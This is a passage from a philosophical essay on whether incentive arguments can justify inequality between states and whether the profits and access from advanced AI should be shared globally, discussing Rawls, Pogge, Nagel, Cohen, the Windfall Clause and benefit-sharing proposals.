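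When workers could clearly see that their better-paid colleagues produced more, unequal pay had no discernible effect on output, attendance or cooperation. They apparently minded the lack of an explanation more than the difference in pay. Cohen had conceded that feeling underpaid can cause a "morose reluctance" that slows people down partly against their will. The experiment supports both this and his claim that the feeling depends on what people believe they are entitled to. If beliefs about fairness can remove the effect of low relative pay, a society with different beliefs might also reduce the discouragement that high earners feel when taxes rise.

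But the experiment also poses a problem for egalitarians. Workers accepted unequal pay when it matched visible differences in output, so many people may think it fair to pay more productive workers more. High earners who share that view may resent equal pay for the same reason that the workers resented unexplained pay differences. Breza and colleagues measured how people react to earning less than a colleague over a single month, so we can't infer from their results how the most productive people would feel after twenty years of earning the same as everyone else.

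### What would separate unable from unwilling

An elasticity measures how people respond to incentives under existing tax laws and ideas about fair pay. If it is low, most people keep working when they take home less, so they are evidently able to. But a high elasticity does not show that people are unable to work as hard for less, because they may have chosen not to.

Cohen distinguishes two versions of the claim that high earners would be unable to work as hard without high pay. They may need things the money buys, such as expensive rest, or they may need the prospect of a reward. This distinction suggests a more useful test. Suppose a hospital stops paying surgeons for extra hours but gives each of them a generous fixed sum every year. If they only needed the money for expensive rest, they could still buy it and should be able to keep up their hours. If their hours fall anyway, they may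 need the prospect of a reward, or they may just prefer to go home. Cohen compares the need for such a prospect to a performing dog's need for a biscuit, which the trainer gives so that the trick will work next time rather than because the dog needs the calories.

To separate the remaining explanations, the hospital could keep pay equal and change something else. It could publish surgeons' results, show them that their colleagues had accepted the same salary, or tell them which extra patients the savings had paid for. If the surgeons then returned to their earlier hours, they were able to work them without higher pay. If they didn't, they might still have responded to a motive nobody had tried. It is therefore easier to show that people can work as much without unequal pay than to show that they can't.

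The best evidence that people are unable, and not just unwilling, to work as well for less pay would come from those who already want to. Researchers could follow committed egalitarians who give away everything they earn above an average income, and compare the amount and quality of their work with that of similar colleagues. If the egalitarians tried for years and still did worse, it would be hard to blame selfishness. The early kibbutz members were people of this kind, though the censuses counted their hours but didn't measure the quality of their work.

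Comparing people who trained before and after a lasting change in pay would also help. A surgeon who has spent twenty years expecting a large salary may lose motivation when it falls, while one who never expected it may not. Cohen had set aside reactions due only to habit, and Rawls likewise denied that the strain on people who lose a favoured position in an unjust society counts against a just society. If surgeons who had grown up with equal pay also worked less, in several countries with different cultures, habit would be a much less plausible explanation.

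Even if these studies all favoured Cohen and showed that nearly every surgeon could work as hard for an equal share, they would not answer Narveson or Casal. Narveson would still say that surgeons have a right to bargain for more, and Casal would still say that they need a real choice of occupation.

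## Whether the argument applies between states

Pogge (1994), in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, imagined citizens of rich countries giving a speech to the world's poor. They say they care deeply about equality, but that nobody can realistically expect rich countries to comply with more egalitarian global rules. Since rules that fail help no one, they conclude, everyone should accept existing inequality. The speech resembles the argument for Lawson's tax cut, with rich countries in place of high earners. Whether the same objection applies depends on what rich countries owe poor ones, and on how far a state resembles a person who makes her own choices.

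### Rawls's duty of assistance

Rawls never extended the difference principle beyond a single society. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he imagined a second choice behind a veil of ignorance, in which representatives of whole peoples choose rules for dealing with one another. They don't know how large or rich their own people is. Rawls thought they would agree to keep treaties, honour human rights and fight only in self-defence. They would also accept a duty to assist what he called burdened societies, which lack the political traditions, skills or resources to maintain decent institutions.

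This duty ends once a burdened society can manage its own affairs, even if it is still relatively poor. Rawls compared the duty to saving for future generations, which a society may stop when it has secured just institutions. He then imagined two just societies, one with a poorer worst-off group than the other. He was indifferent to a transfer that would help the poorer group and leave both societies just. Global maximin favours the transfer, and so does prioritarianism unless the richer society loses much more than the poorer group gains.

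Rawls objected mainly to principles that would require transfers forever. He conceded that an egalitarian principle with its own cut-off might differ from his duty of assistance only in practical matters of taxation. *Global justice without end?* also defends a cut-off, but a higher one. It would end transfers when a society respects the right to an adequate standard of living, whereas Rawls would end them when a society is decent and secures subsistence.

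### The country that industrialises

Rawls's main example concerns two countries with liberal or decent governments and equal populations and wealth. One decides to industrialise and save more, while the other prefers a leisurely, pastoral life. Some decades later the first is twice as wealthy as the other. A global egalitarian principle without a cut-off would require taxing the first country for the other's benefit for as long as the gap lasted, which Rawls found unacceptable. He thought the same of a second case, in which one country falls behind because its people freely choose to have larger families.

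Rawls's stated reason is that both peoples were free to choose and are responsible for their choices, so neither should have to pay for the other's. But much of the example's force may come from incentives, because a country that expects to lose whatever it gains has little reason to save. He made a similar argument elsewhere, claiming that an asset tends to deteriorate unless a definite agent is responsible for it and bears the loss from neglecting it.

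The two arguments support different taxes. Suppose two countries each start with 100 units of well-being per generation. One gives up 30 units to industrialise, so it has 70 in this generation and 200 in the next. The other has 100 in both.

| Tax on the industrial country in the second generation | Its total over both generations | The pastoral country's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 270 | 200 |
| 35 | 235 | 235 |
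| 50 | 220 | 250 |
| 70 | 200 | 270 |

The first country would have had 200 in total if it had stayed pastoral, so it still gains by industrialising at any tax below 70. Incentives therefore limit the tax without ruling it out. A tax of 50 would equalise the second generation, but it seems unfair, since the country that made the sacrifice would end up with less overall than the other. An egalitarian who counts the sacrifice would set the tax at 35. Rawls's answer of zero requires an appeal to responsibility.

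The incentive argument becomes stronger when more countries share the gain. If ten countries of this size divided the extra 100 units equally, the country that saved would keep 10 and end up with 180, so it would do better not to save.

The incentive and responsibility arguments also depend on different facts. If the people of the first country would save just as much under the tax, the incentive argument fails, but Rawls could still appeal to responsibility. If the second country had also tried to industrialise but a long drought had ruined its efforts, its poverty would not be a choice, yet the tax would discourage saving just as much. Rawls's cut-off would still apply after the drought if the country's institutions survived, so the responsibility argument supports the cut-off only in cases like the one he chose.

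Even in Rawls's example, most of the pastoral country's working adults decades later were children, or not yet born, when it made its choice. Within a society, Rawls did not think a child's prospects should depend on how much her parents earned or saved. To hold the next generation responsible, he has to treat a people as a single agent that lives through many generations. The example also compares the two countries' wealth but not their leisure. If the pastoral country is as content as Rawls describes, its people may be no worse off. In that case, a global principle based on overall well-being would not tax the other country either.

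### The case for a global difference principle

Rawls could answer the drought case by doubting that luck often explains why countries are poor. He thought a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and the industriousness of its people. His examples were Japan, which prospered with few resources, and Argentina, which had plenty and struggled. Pogge replied that foreigners help create the bad government Rawls deplored, because foreign companies bribe officials and powerful governments keep their preferred politicians in office. Pogge thought nobody could end this corruption while the gap in wealth remained so large. If he was right, even representatives who cared only about just institutions at home would have a reason to limit inequality between countries.

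Charles Beitz made the best-known case for a global difference principle in the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) quotes his argument that national borders do not mark the limits of social obligation, because economic cooperation crosses them. If trade and international institutions form a global basic structure, people behind the veil of ignorance should not know their nationality. They would then choose principles for the whole world, with the same concern for the worst off that Rawls expected within one society. In earlier work, Pogge called nationality "just one further deep contingency", like race, sex or social class.

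Brian Barry doubted that trade creates obligations of this kind. He pointed out that prehistoric peoples exchanged pottery and weapons, yet nobody thinks this made them members of one cooperative enterprise. Modern trade has far more elaborate rules than prehistoric barter, so the comparison may be unfair to Beitz. But if obligations depend on cooperation, a rich country could reduce its obligations by trading less. The political theorist Simon Caney avoids this problem. He argues that if it is unfair for people to have worse opportunities because of their class or ethnicity, it is also unfair when the cause is their nationality, whether or not their countries interact.

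Pogge's own proposal was modest. Each country would keep control of its natural resources but pay a tax on those it chose to extract or pollute, and the money would go to the global poor. He suggested raising up to 1 per cent of world output, then about $270 billion a year. A charge of $2 on each barrel of oil would have raised about a sixth of that and added about five cents to the price of a gallon of petrol. Incentives shaped both the tax rate and the way the money would be shared out. Pogge wanted the scheme to do as much as possible for the world's poorest people in the long run, so the rate could not be so high that it shrank the economy and reduced revenue. He would have allocated money by a country's average income and population, since a government that could get more by having poorer citizens might neglect them.

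This is a maximin policy that takes people's responses as given, like the maximin tax schedules economists calculate for a single country. But Pogge denied that it takes money from its natural owners. Someone has to decide who owns the oil under a country and on what terms, and no arrangement is a neutral starting point. His tax places some burden on people born in countries with oil, but full national ownership heavily burdens those born in countries without it.

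### Nagel and the need for a sovereign

Thomas Nagel took the opposite view in 2005, in an article translated into Spanish as *El problema de la justicia global*. He accepted that rich people owe help to anyone facing starvation or an early death from preventable disease, but he considered this a humanitarian duty, which depends on how badly off people are in absolute terms. He thought that duties of justice, which also concern the gap between people, exist only among those who share a sovereign state.

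He had two reasons. The first, which he took from Thomas Hobbes, is that just institutions require many people to coordinate their actions, and even well-meaning people cannot do this without assurance that others will do their part. Nagel thought only a government able to enforce its laws could provide that assurance. The second is that a state exercises power over its citizens and in their name, so they are partly responsible for the inequalities it produces and owe one another a justification for them.

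On this view, nobody has a duty to create the relationship from which duties of justice arise. Nagel compared that relationship to marriage and parenthood. People who have children owe them a great deal, but nobody has to have children. A rich state could therefore refuse closer union with poor ones without acting unjustly, even if it refused in order to avoid the obligations that would follow. This is the clearest support for allowing a state to cite its own unwillingness, but it depends on the second reason. If lack of assurance were the only obstacle, states that wanted a just world would have good reason to try to remove it.

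Nagel's argument counts more strongly against a global difference principle than against prioritarianism. Like Nagel's humanitarian duties, the extra weight a prioritarian gives to the badly off does not depend on how they compare with anyone else. In Parfit's analogy, people at high altitude find it hard to breathe whether or not others are lower down. The prioritarian formula does not mention citizenship, so anyone who applies it only within a country needs a separate reason for leaving foreigners out. A prioritarian would disagree with Nagel mainly about where the duty stops, since the formula still gives some extra weight to people who are poor but not desperate. But a prioritarian could accept a global ranking of outcomes and still think that governments have special duties to their own citizens.

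### Bankers, academics and generals

Cohen did not settle these questions, but several of his examples cross borders. In the 1960s Harold Wilson's government defended some of its economic policies by saying that international bankers, the "gnomes of Zurich", would punish Britain if it chose differently. Cohen noticed that ministers treated the bankers' behaviour as a fact to work around. People might have thought the bankers should behave differently, but nobody thought it was the British government's place to call on them to do so, because they were foreigners.

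The British academics who said that "academics" would go abroad also gave the government a reason to give way, but their fellow citizens could ask them whether they ought to leave. By referring to themselves in the third person, the academics presented themselves almost as foreigners.

Cohen also mentioned negotiations between rich and poor countries. Someone who believes that all human beings should form one community would think less of a rich country's argument if its representatives could not defend it face to face with the people it affects. Someone who does not believe this would find the failure uninteresting. Failing the interpersonal test shows a lack of community, but not who should belong to one.

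His reason for wanting community within a country may partly apply between states. He thought that citizens do not really make policy together if some of them cannot justify conduct that they force the others to plan around. Governments that negotiate a tax treaty or the rules of world trade also claim to be making policy together. This gives a poor country's delegates some basis for asking why a rich country would not comply, even if the two have nothing else in common, but it does not establish that they must share equally.

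Rawls came close to treating unwillingness as a limit on justice between peoples. Cohen quotes a manuscript in which Rawls wrote that people will support the difference principle only if they feel a closeness that "cannot be expected in a society of states". In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls said that the weakness of such feelings limits what one can sensibly propose. A sceptic might object that this lets people owe foreigners less because they care less about them. But Rawls also thought that peoples who cooperate can come to care about and make sacrifices for each other, and that good leaders should work against indifference. So on his own account the limit can change, and those who benefit from it have some responsibility for changing it.

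### What changes when the agent is a state

A finance minister who agrees to a global tax gives up other people's money, whereas a surgeon who accepts lower pay gives up her own. That is a good reason for the minister to be careful, but it does not reduce what those people owe. Similarly, a lawyer managing a client's estate should not be generous with it, but she still has to pay the client's debts.

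It is also unclear what a personal prerogative could mean for a state. People have permission to favour themselves because they have their own lives to lead. A state has no life apart from its citizens' lives, so any similar permission it has must come from theirs. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a claim to benefit from advanced technology wherever they live, and reports that one person in ten lives on the equivalent of less than $3 a day. Suppose a citizen with $60,000 a year pays 1 per cent of it in tax, and the $600 goes to one of these people. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, as in the example of the doctor who preferred to write fiction, the recipient gains about 43 times as much as the citizen loses. Even if half the money were lost on the way, the ratio would be about 24. The doctor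 needed a weight of 5 on her own interests to justify her whole premium, so a prerogative of that size could not excuse refusing to pay this tax.

Citizens might also have special duties to one another that outweigh some of what they owe to foreigners. Pogge accepted this kind of partiality, but only under fair rules. Parents may spend money on their own sons and not on other people's daughters, but they may not vote to keep girls out of universities. He thought a government may likewise concentrate on its own citizens, but it may not use its bargaining power to impose trade rules that keep other countries poor.

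Voters disagree, and this affects who can honestly make the argument. Pogge pointed out that "we" changes meaning in the speech to the global poor, since the "we" who care deeply about equality are a small part of the population, while the "we" who would not comply include nearly everyone. A voter who has campaigned for a global tax can truthfully say that her country will refuse to pay it without helping to make that true, whereas a voter who opposed the tax is in the same position as the academics. Pogge thought that supporters should at least try to persuade their fellow citizens before declaring the tax impracticable. A minister who cites public opinion after spending years inflaming it has less excuse than one who lost an election over foreign aid.

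### Refusing to share and being unable to share alone

A state willing to contribute may still have a good reason not to go first. If it raises taxes alone, mobile companies and workers can leave for another country, as some footballers and inventors do. They could not avoid the increase by moving if every country raised taxes together. One country therefore faces a tighter incentive constraint than all rich countries acting together.

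Suppose that contributing costs a state 1 unit, all of which reaches the poor, and that a state that contributes alone loses 2 more units as companies move abroad. Suppose also that an agreement would collapse if the state stayed out. The table shows how much the state's citizens must care about the poor before contributing seems worthwhile to them.

| Choice | Cost to the state | Amount that reaches the poor | Least value citizens must place on 1 unit for the poor |
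|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute alone | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Join a binding agreement between two states | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Join a binding agreement among ten states | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

A state that won't contribute alone isn't necessarily selfish, since it may value a unit for the poor at less than 3 of its own. If it also refuses to join nine others in a binding agreement, and its government represents its citizens, they must value a unit for the poor at less than a tenth of a unit for themselves. So a government that says it is holding back only because it lacks assurance that others will contribute should be willing to sign, and to help design, an agreement that provides that assurance. If it works to block one, it is probably just unwilling to contribute.

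An agreement may survive without a particular state, which can then stay out and attract companies that leave the member states. Pogge therefore wanted sanctions, but did not think they required a world government. He proposed that if a country failed to pay, all the others would charge duties on its exports until they had raised the missing amount and the cost of collection. Most countries export between 10 and 50 per cent of what they produce, so duties of 2 to 10 per cent would recover a debt of 1 per cent of national output, before collection costs and any fall in trade. The proposal partly answers Nagel, since it suggests states could assure one another of compliance without a common sovereign. It would not work if most of the rich countries refused together, because nobody would be left to enforce the rules against them.

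Security can give a state a better reason to hold back. Hobbes, whom Nagel quotes, compared rulers to gladiators with their weapons pointed at one another. A government may reasonably fear that a rival will turn shared technology into weapons, or spend on its army what it saves on hospitals. This reason rests on what the rival will do, not on the government's own unwillingness to share. But it justifies withholding only what the rival could use to strengthen its military. It would not excuse a refusal to pay for vaccines in a country that threatens nobody.

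Rivals can also help create the danger they cite. Cohen imagined Soviet generals telling Lithuania's independence movement to give up, since otherwise the army would intervene and many people would die. The Lithuanians could use the same argument to tell the generals to stay at home, since Lithuanians would resist an intervention and many people would die. Each side's premise is true because of what that side intends, and we can't tell from the form of the argument whose intention is justified. Two states that each refuse to share because the other is hostile may be in a similar position, and each can fairly ask what the other would accept in return for ending the threat. Pogge suggested one such bargain, in which rich countries would give up their exclusive claim to their wealth and the others would give up the right to develop dangerous technologies on their own.

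States have sometimes paid for a moral aim without waiting for others to do the same. In the nineteenth century, Britain enforced a ban on the slave trade at sea against ships of any country. According to Pogge, it bore the whole cost of enforcement, lost trade with Latin America and could not expect much in return. This case counts against the claim that governments never behave this way, though it cannot show how often they will. A rich country that could afford to act first therefore has to explain why it is waiting, even when its rivals have promised nothing.

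## Proposals for sharing the gains from advanced AI

Proposals for sharing the gains from advanced AI have to account for reluctance among both companies and states. Companies may build less if they expect to give away the proceeds, and states may refuse to share unless other countries accept their terms. In either case, they may be responding to real costs and dangers, or they may be holding out to get more.

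### Who holds the chips, the models and the revenue

Most of the equipment for building advanced AI is in the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 per cent of the computing power for AI added since 2022 has gone there and about 10 per cent to China. Ownership is concentrated too. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* projects that these companies will spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which is more than Argentina produces in a year.

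China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developers of ChatGPT and Claude, earn between them. Chipmakers also profit from AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip. A profit-sharing rule that covered only the developers of AI models could miss much of the money.

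Far more people can use AI than can profit from owning it. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, so that anyone can download them. The World Bank lists eight families of these open-weight models, including Llama from the United States and Qwen from China, and says local developers can adapt them to their own languages without large investments. But someone who downloads a model still needs computers to run it, and its users need electricity, a device and usually an internet connection. By April 2025 nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries had taken up ChatGPT, compared with 0.7 per cent in low-income countries. Because these figures leave out people without internet access, the relative gap between whole populations is wider.

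Poor countries can benefit from AI without owning advanced models. In Ghana, a mathematics tutor called Rori works by text message on basic phones, and the World Bank reports that pupils gained nearly a year of learning for about $5 each. Open-weight models make such tools cheaper to build, but they do little to spread the income from chips and data centres. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that without redistribution a narrow group will probably capture the gains from faster growth, and suggests that this group will be the owners of AI labs and data centres.

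### The claim that everyone should benefit

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh compare two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the design secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the modern seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the design for free. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer five arguments for a universal claim to material benefit, which is not met by giving people an opportunity they have no means of using.

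One argument for sharing the gains from advanced AI appeals to human rights. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) includes a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits, and people's need for food, health or education can override an owner's exclusive control of a technology that would provide them. This argument no longer applies once people have these basic goods. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also concede that most uses of AI are not yet necessary for securing anyone's rights.

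Their argument from beneficence has no such ceiling. Its premise is that someone who can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice ought to do it. AI is expensive to build, so a developer might deny that the sacrifice is small. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that one should measure the sacrifice against the gain. By that standard, giving up $1 billion is a minor sacrifice if it brings other people benefits worth $50 billion. Some philosophers reply that the absolute size of a sacrifice always matters.

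Another argument is based on luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than a child born in a high-income country. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that this is unfair and that people who control powerful technology should use it to reduce the unfairness. A critic could agree that it is unfair but deny that people who did not cause it have a duty to correct it.

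In their "global tree of knowledge" argument, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that AI developers draw on centuries of mathematics and on the work of today's teachers, miners and taxpayers. They argue that those who profit from this shared knowledge and work should give something back, and that those who contribute to it should get something in return. But it is hard to see what young children or the inhabitants of remote islands have contributed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that nobody can trace each person's contribution, so the best practical course is to share with everyone. That is a good reason for a universal scheme, but it does not show that the islanders have earned a share.

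Their last argument extends Beitz and Caney's case for global justice. Technology companies benefit from world trade rules that are unfair to poor countries, so they have a special reason to help remedy that unfairness.

None of these arguments requires equal shares. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh allow larger returns for people who contribute more, and reject only an exclusive right to the benefits. They rely on the design of institutions to keep people investing. Their claim supports sharing the gains but does not specify how much, so either a small levy on AI profits or a very large one could satisfy it.

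The larger returns are hard to reconcile with the argument from luck. If a child's prospects should not depend on where she is born, it is unclear why an engineer's income should depend on a rare talent or a childhood near a good university. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh observe that luck often decides which research succeeds, as when penicillin appeared in a stray Petri dish. Cohen would allow the engineer extra pay for special burdens, but would ask why good luck should earn her more. If the reason is that she will not do the work otherwise, the larger return is an incentive and needs the same defence as a surgeon's pay.

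### The Windfall Clause and what followed

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a commitment by AI companies to donate a meaningful part of any profits above a very high threshold. The threshold could be a noticeable fraction of world economic output (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*). Companies would keep all profits below the threshold, so the clause should hardly affect ordinary investment.

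The proposal also relies on companies signing before they make large profits. If a company thinks it has one chance in a thousand of owing $500 billion, the promise costs it $500 million on average, and it may gain as much from a better reputation. Once the profits arrive, keeping the promise costs the full $500 billion, so the company has a strong temptation to back out. Dennis and colleagues therefore think companies are more likely to pay if the commitment is legally binding from the start.

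OpenAI tried something similar by capping its investors' returns at a high level. Anything beyond the cap was to go to a non-profit. By January 2025 it was reportedly planning to abandon this structure to attract investors, and later that year it replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares. At the time, Dennis and colleagues found no other company in the AI supply chain that was required by its structure to distribute profits above a threshold. Anthropic's legal form lets it balance its shareholders' interests against a public purpose, but does not oblige it to give profits away.

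OpenAI's experience shows how weak a voluntary cap on returns can be when the company that set it needs money and competitors offer investors unlimited returns. It does not prove that investors would have refused to fund OpenAI under the cap, since they may just have preferred better terms. A rule that covered every developer would remove the disadvantage of having a cap when competitors do not.

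The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* instead favours predistribution, drawing on a reading of Rawls. This means spreading skills and economic power before income arises, for example by investing fairly in everyone's education. Poor people would then depend less on a company's promise or on what other winners later agree to give up, although someone would still have to pay for the investment.

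### Sharing resources, access or money

Dennis and colleagues distinguish three things that companies and states could share: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and financial proceeds. Sharing each of these affects incentives differently.

Access is often the cheapest form of sharing for a developer. As of January 2025, the standard paid version of ChatGPT cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Someone there might pay $3 but never $20. If serving that customer costs the company less than $3, a lower local price would raise its profits. Netflix and Microsoft already vary their prices by country for this reason. The company loses money only if it charges less than the service costs, or if customers in rich countries disguise their location to get the lower price. A developer therefore can't reject every form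 of sharing by arguing that it would discourage investment.

Money is more flexible, because recipients can spend it on clinics or roads as well as AI. A company could pay it out directly, or governments could tax AI profits and increase foreign aid. A public fund could also buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. Investors will factor in any expected levy before they build, so its effect on incentives depends on its size and which profits it covers. A lack of political will is another obstacle. In 2023 only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations' aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income.

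Development resources include chips, data, skilled staff and knowledge of how to train models. Several countries could set up a shared pool of computing power, as European states share the particle physics laboratory CERN. Chips are scarce, so giving them to one group leaves fewer for others, and the recipients may become competitors. Dennis and colleagues warn that this could slow the most advanced research and delay benefits for everyone, including the recipients. One resource may also be of little use without the rest. A country without engineers cannot do much with chips, for example, and only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India reportedly stayed there in 2022.

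The kinds of sharing that cost providers least tend to leave recipients most dependent on them. A developer that offers access through its own computers can withdraw it at any time. A country with its own chips and engineers could carry on without that access. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's standard of material benefit does not settle how much this independence should count. Maximin and prioritarianism do not settle it either, unless one counts independence as part of well-being or expects a dependent country to end up poorer.

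Some methods reward inventors without giving them exclusive control. A government or charity can offer a prize for a useful system, or promise in advance to buy it if it works. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) recommends patent pools and licences with different terms for different users, both of which have helped poor countries get medicines. "Global Majority" here means roughly the developing world. According to the paper, such arrangements should preserve "fair incentives for innovators".

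### Safety conditions and the cost of losing a race

Sharing a powerful AI system can also spread danger, so *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, Oxford, December 2025) defines benefit-sharing as a fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". The framework combines redistribution of economic gains, transfers of technology and skills, and measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

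Other proposals use benefits to persuade states to accept safety rules. A country that regulates AI strictly bears the costs while everyone else gets some of the added safety, so it may prefer to leave regulation to others. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a post on American strategy written by September 2024, suggests that a coalition could compensate its members for the burden of regulation. It compares this to the Marshall Plan, through which the United States helped Western Europe recover after the Second World War and gained allies and markets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that rich countries have a security interest in including poorer ones, because misuse of AI anywhere could threaten rich countries too.

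Sharing might also discourage a dangerous race. A state that expects to get nothing if a rival builds powerful AI first has a strong reason to compete, and may cut corners on safety to win. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a state, competing costs 20, and it has a 40 per cent chance of winning. The table shows how its choice depends on what the leading state offers. It leaves out the danger from a rushed system, which would make competing less attractive in every row.

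| The leading state's offer | Average value of competing | Average value of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 0 |
| 30 if the other state stays out | 20 | 30 |
| 30 unless the other state wins, even if it competes | 38 | 30 |
| 30 if the other state stays out, with a 60 per cent chance that the leader pays | 20 | 18 |
| 30 if the other state stays out, after sharing technology that raises its chance of winning to 60 per cent | 40 | 30 |

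Only the second offer persuades the other state to stay out. A payment that it would get even after competing reduces its loss if it is defeated, but does not make staying out worthwhile unless it is above 50. Sharing technology can make matters worse by improving a lagging state's chance of winning, a possibility that Dennis and colleagues also find in formal models of AI competition. A scheme to prevent a race may therefore need conditions that a scheme to reduce poverty would not.

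The fourth offer fails because the other state doubts the promise. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests outside inspections, small reversible steps and valuable assets that a state would forfeit if it broke the agreement. But these remedies may fail if advanced AI makes one state so powerful that it no longer fears penalties. A rival might then want a say in how the leader uses its systems, or technology to protect itself. The post calls this power-sharing and distinguishes it from sharing benefits that leave the balance of power largely unchanged.

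### "We will invest only if we keep the returns"

A developer who opposes sharing may argue that governments should leave AI profits alone because AI will benefit the poor and nobody will build it without large profits. Assessing this argument requires separating the return investors need from any return above that.

Suppose a project costs $10 billion and has a one in five chance of success. Investors break even on average if a success brings them $50 billion, because each success has to pay for itself and four failures. If they also want $10 billion for waiting and bearing the risk, they will invest only if they expect to keep at least $60 billion from a success. The table compares two ways of sharing the proceeds.

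| Proceeds of a success | Investors keep if they give up half of everything | Investors keep if they give up half of anything above $60 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $80 billion | $40 billion, so they do not invest | $70 billion |
| $200 billion | $100 billion | $130 billion |

If it takes $60 billion of income to get the project built and success would bring in $200 billion, the remaining $140 billion is economic rent. An economist who takes investors' behaviour as given would try to collect as much of the rent as possible and leave the $60 billion to the investors. Collecting only from income above a threshold does this better than collecting a share of all income, because it does not stop the smaller project.

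The calculation is harder in practice because nobody knows the chance of success. After a success, a government may ignore the failures and count $190 billion as profit. Investors who expect this will avoid risky projects. But developers have an interest in exaggerating the risk. The argument also assumes that nobody else would build the system. If a rival would have finished it a year later, the poor lose only a year's benefits when the first developer decides not to build it.

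A follower of Cohen could ask investors to justify refusing to invest for less than the full $200 billion. They can justify needing the first $50 billion, since with less they would lose money on average. Whether they can justify the next $10 billion depends partly on who they are, because a pension fund has to protect its members' savings, while a billionaire can bear a loss without much hardship. Investors who would accept $60 billion are bluffing when they say they need the other $140 billion, so the argument's factual premise is false. If some really would refuse $130 billion because they resented the levy, their own choice would be making the premise true, and the poor could ask them to justify it.

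This does not answer part of Cohen's objection, because some of the $10 billion cost is pay. Leading AI researchers can earn over $1 million a year. If a researcher would be no worse off than other people on a tenth of that, she raises the project's cost by holding out for more. Her salary is a cost to her employer, though much of it is economic rent to her. A windfall levy on companies would not capture that rent, and a follower of Cohen would still ask her to justify it.

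A Rawlsian would want the law to set the threshold and let a company that paid what it owed keep the rest. Inequality beyond that point would have to benefit the worst off, and rent fails this test if investors would build just as much without it. No international levy of this kind exists. A developer may fairly say that it can't give away half its profits alone, because investors would move to its rivals. But it then has a duty to help establish a common rule, and it can't use the lack of one as an excuse if it lobbies against it.

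A personal prerogative does little to justify keeping a very large fortune. On the earlier assumptions about the doctor, someone who may count her own interests five times as heavily as other people's can keep an income of up to five times theirs, or $100,000 a year if they live on $20,000. To keep $20 million a year, she would have to be allowed to count her own interests a thousand times as heavily. The prerogative might let an engineer refuse to start a company that would take over her life, but it does not follow that she may keep whatever the company earns if she does start it.

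Maximin and prioritarianism both support collecting the rent, since owners of large AI fortunes are well off. The two principles may differ on who should receive it. Half of the rent in the example is $70 billion. Divided equally among about 8 billion people, it would give each person less than $9. If it all went to the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, each would get about $100. Under maximin, the money goes to the very worst off, even where most of it would be lost before reaching them. A prioritarian might give some of it to slightly less poor people who cost less to reach.

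### "We will share only with those who accept our terms"

A state that hosts leading developers can similarly argue that poor countries should accept its conditions for sharing its technology, because they will gain from the technology and the state will not share it otherwise. Whether this argument is fair depends on what the conditions are for.

Some conditions respond to a danger in the technology. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a state has good reason to ask recipients to guard it and control who uses it. Other conditions take advantage of the recipient's lack of alternatives. Dennis and colleagues mention restrictions on developing competing models, and requirements to buy cloud computing only from the company that provides the benefits. A ban on training powerful models could serve either purpose. One test is whether the state would accept the same rule for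 itself. If it wants inspectors in other countries' data centres but keeps them out of its own, it is probably protecting its lead as well as its safety.

The appropriate conditions also depend on the kind of benefit. A cash transfer for clinics needs fewer safety conditions than a powerful model because it is much less dangerous. A state might still offer cash in return for regulation, as payment for a useful service. This is different from refusing to fund clinics until the recipient votes with the donor at the United Nations.

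Under Cohen's interpersonal test, the state's delegates would have to defend their terms to a health minister whose clinics need the technology. They could defend restrictions meant to stop criminals from stealing a dangerous model by citing a threat that does not depend on their own wishes. But if they want her country's vote, they can only say that they will withhold the technology unless her country votes with them. Dennis and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a state restricts technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offers to lift the restrictions in return for concessions. This is closer to the kidnapper's argument than a surgeon's pay demand is, because the state takes the technology away before offering to give it back.

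A Rawlsian would look for public terms that apply to every recipient and that recipients have helped to write. Present arrangements fall well short. In 2024, a United Nations advisory body reported that 118 countries were party to none of seven major AI governance agreements and initiatives outside the UN, while the seven rich democracies of the G7 were party to all of them. The purpose of Rawls's duty of assistance is to help societies manage their own affairs, so terms that keep a recipient dependent also defeat that purpose.

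A state may also argue that its citizens are permitted to protect themselves. This can justify security conditions that burden other countries to some degree, and perhaps withholding military technology from a hostile rival. The argument gives much less support to commercial conditions, since small gains to well-off citizens rarely outweigh large losses to people living on $3 a day.

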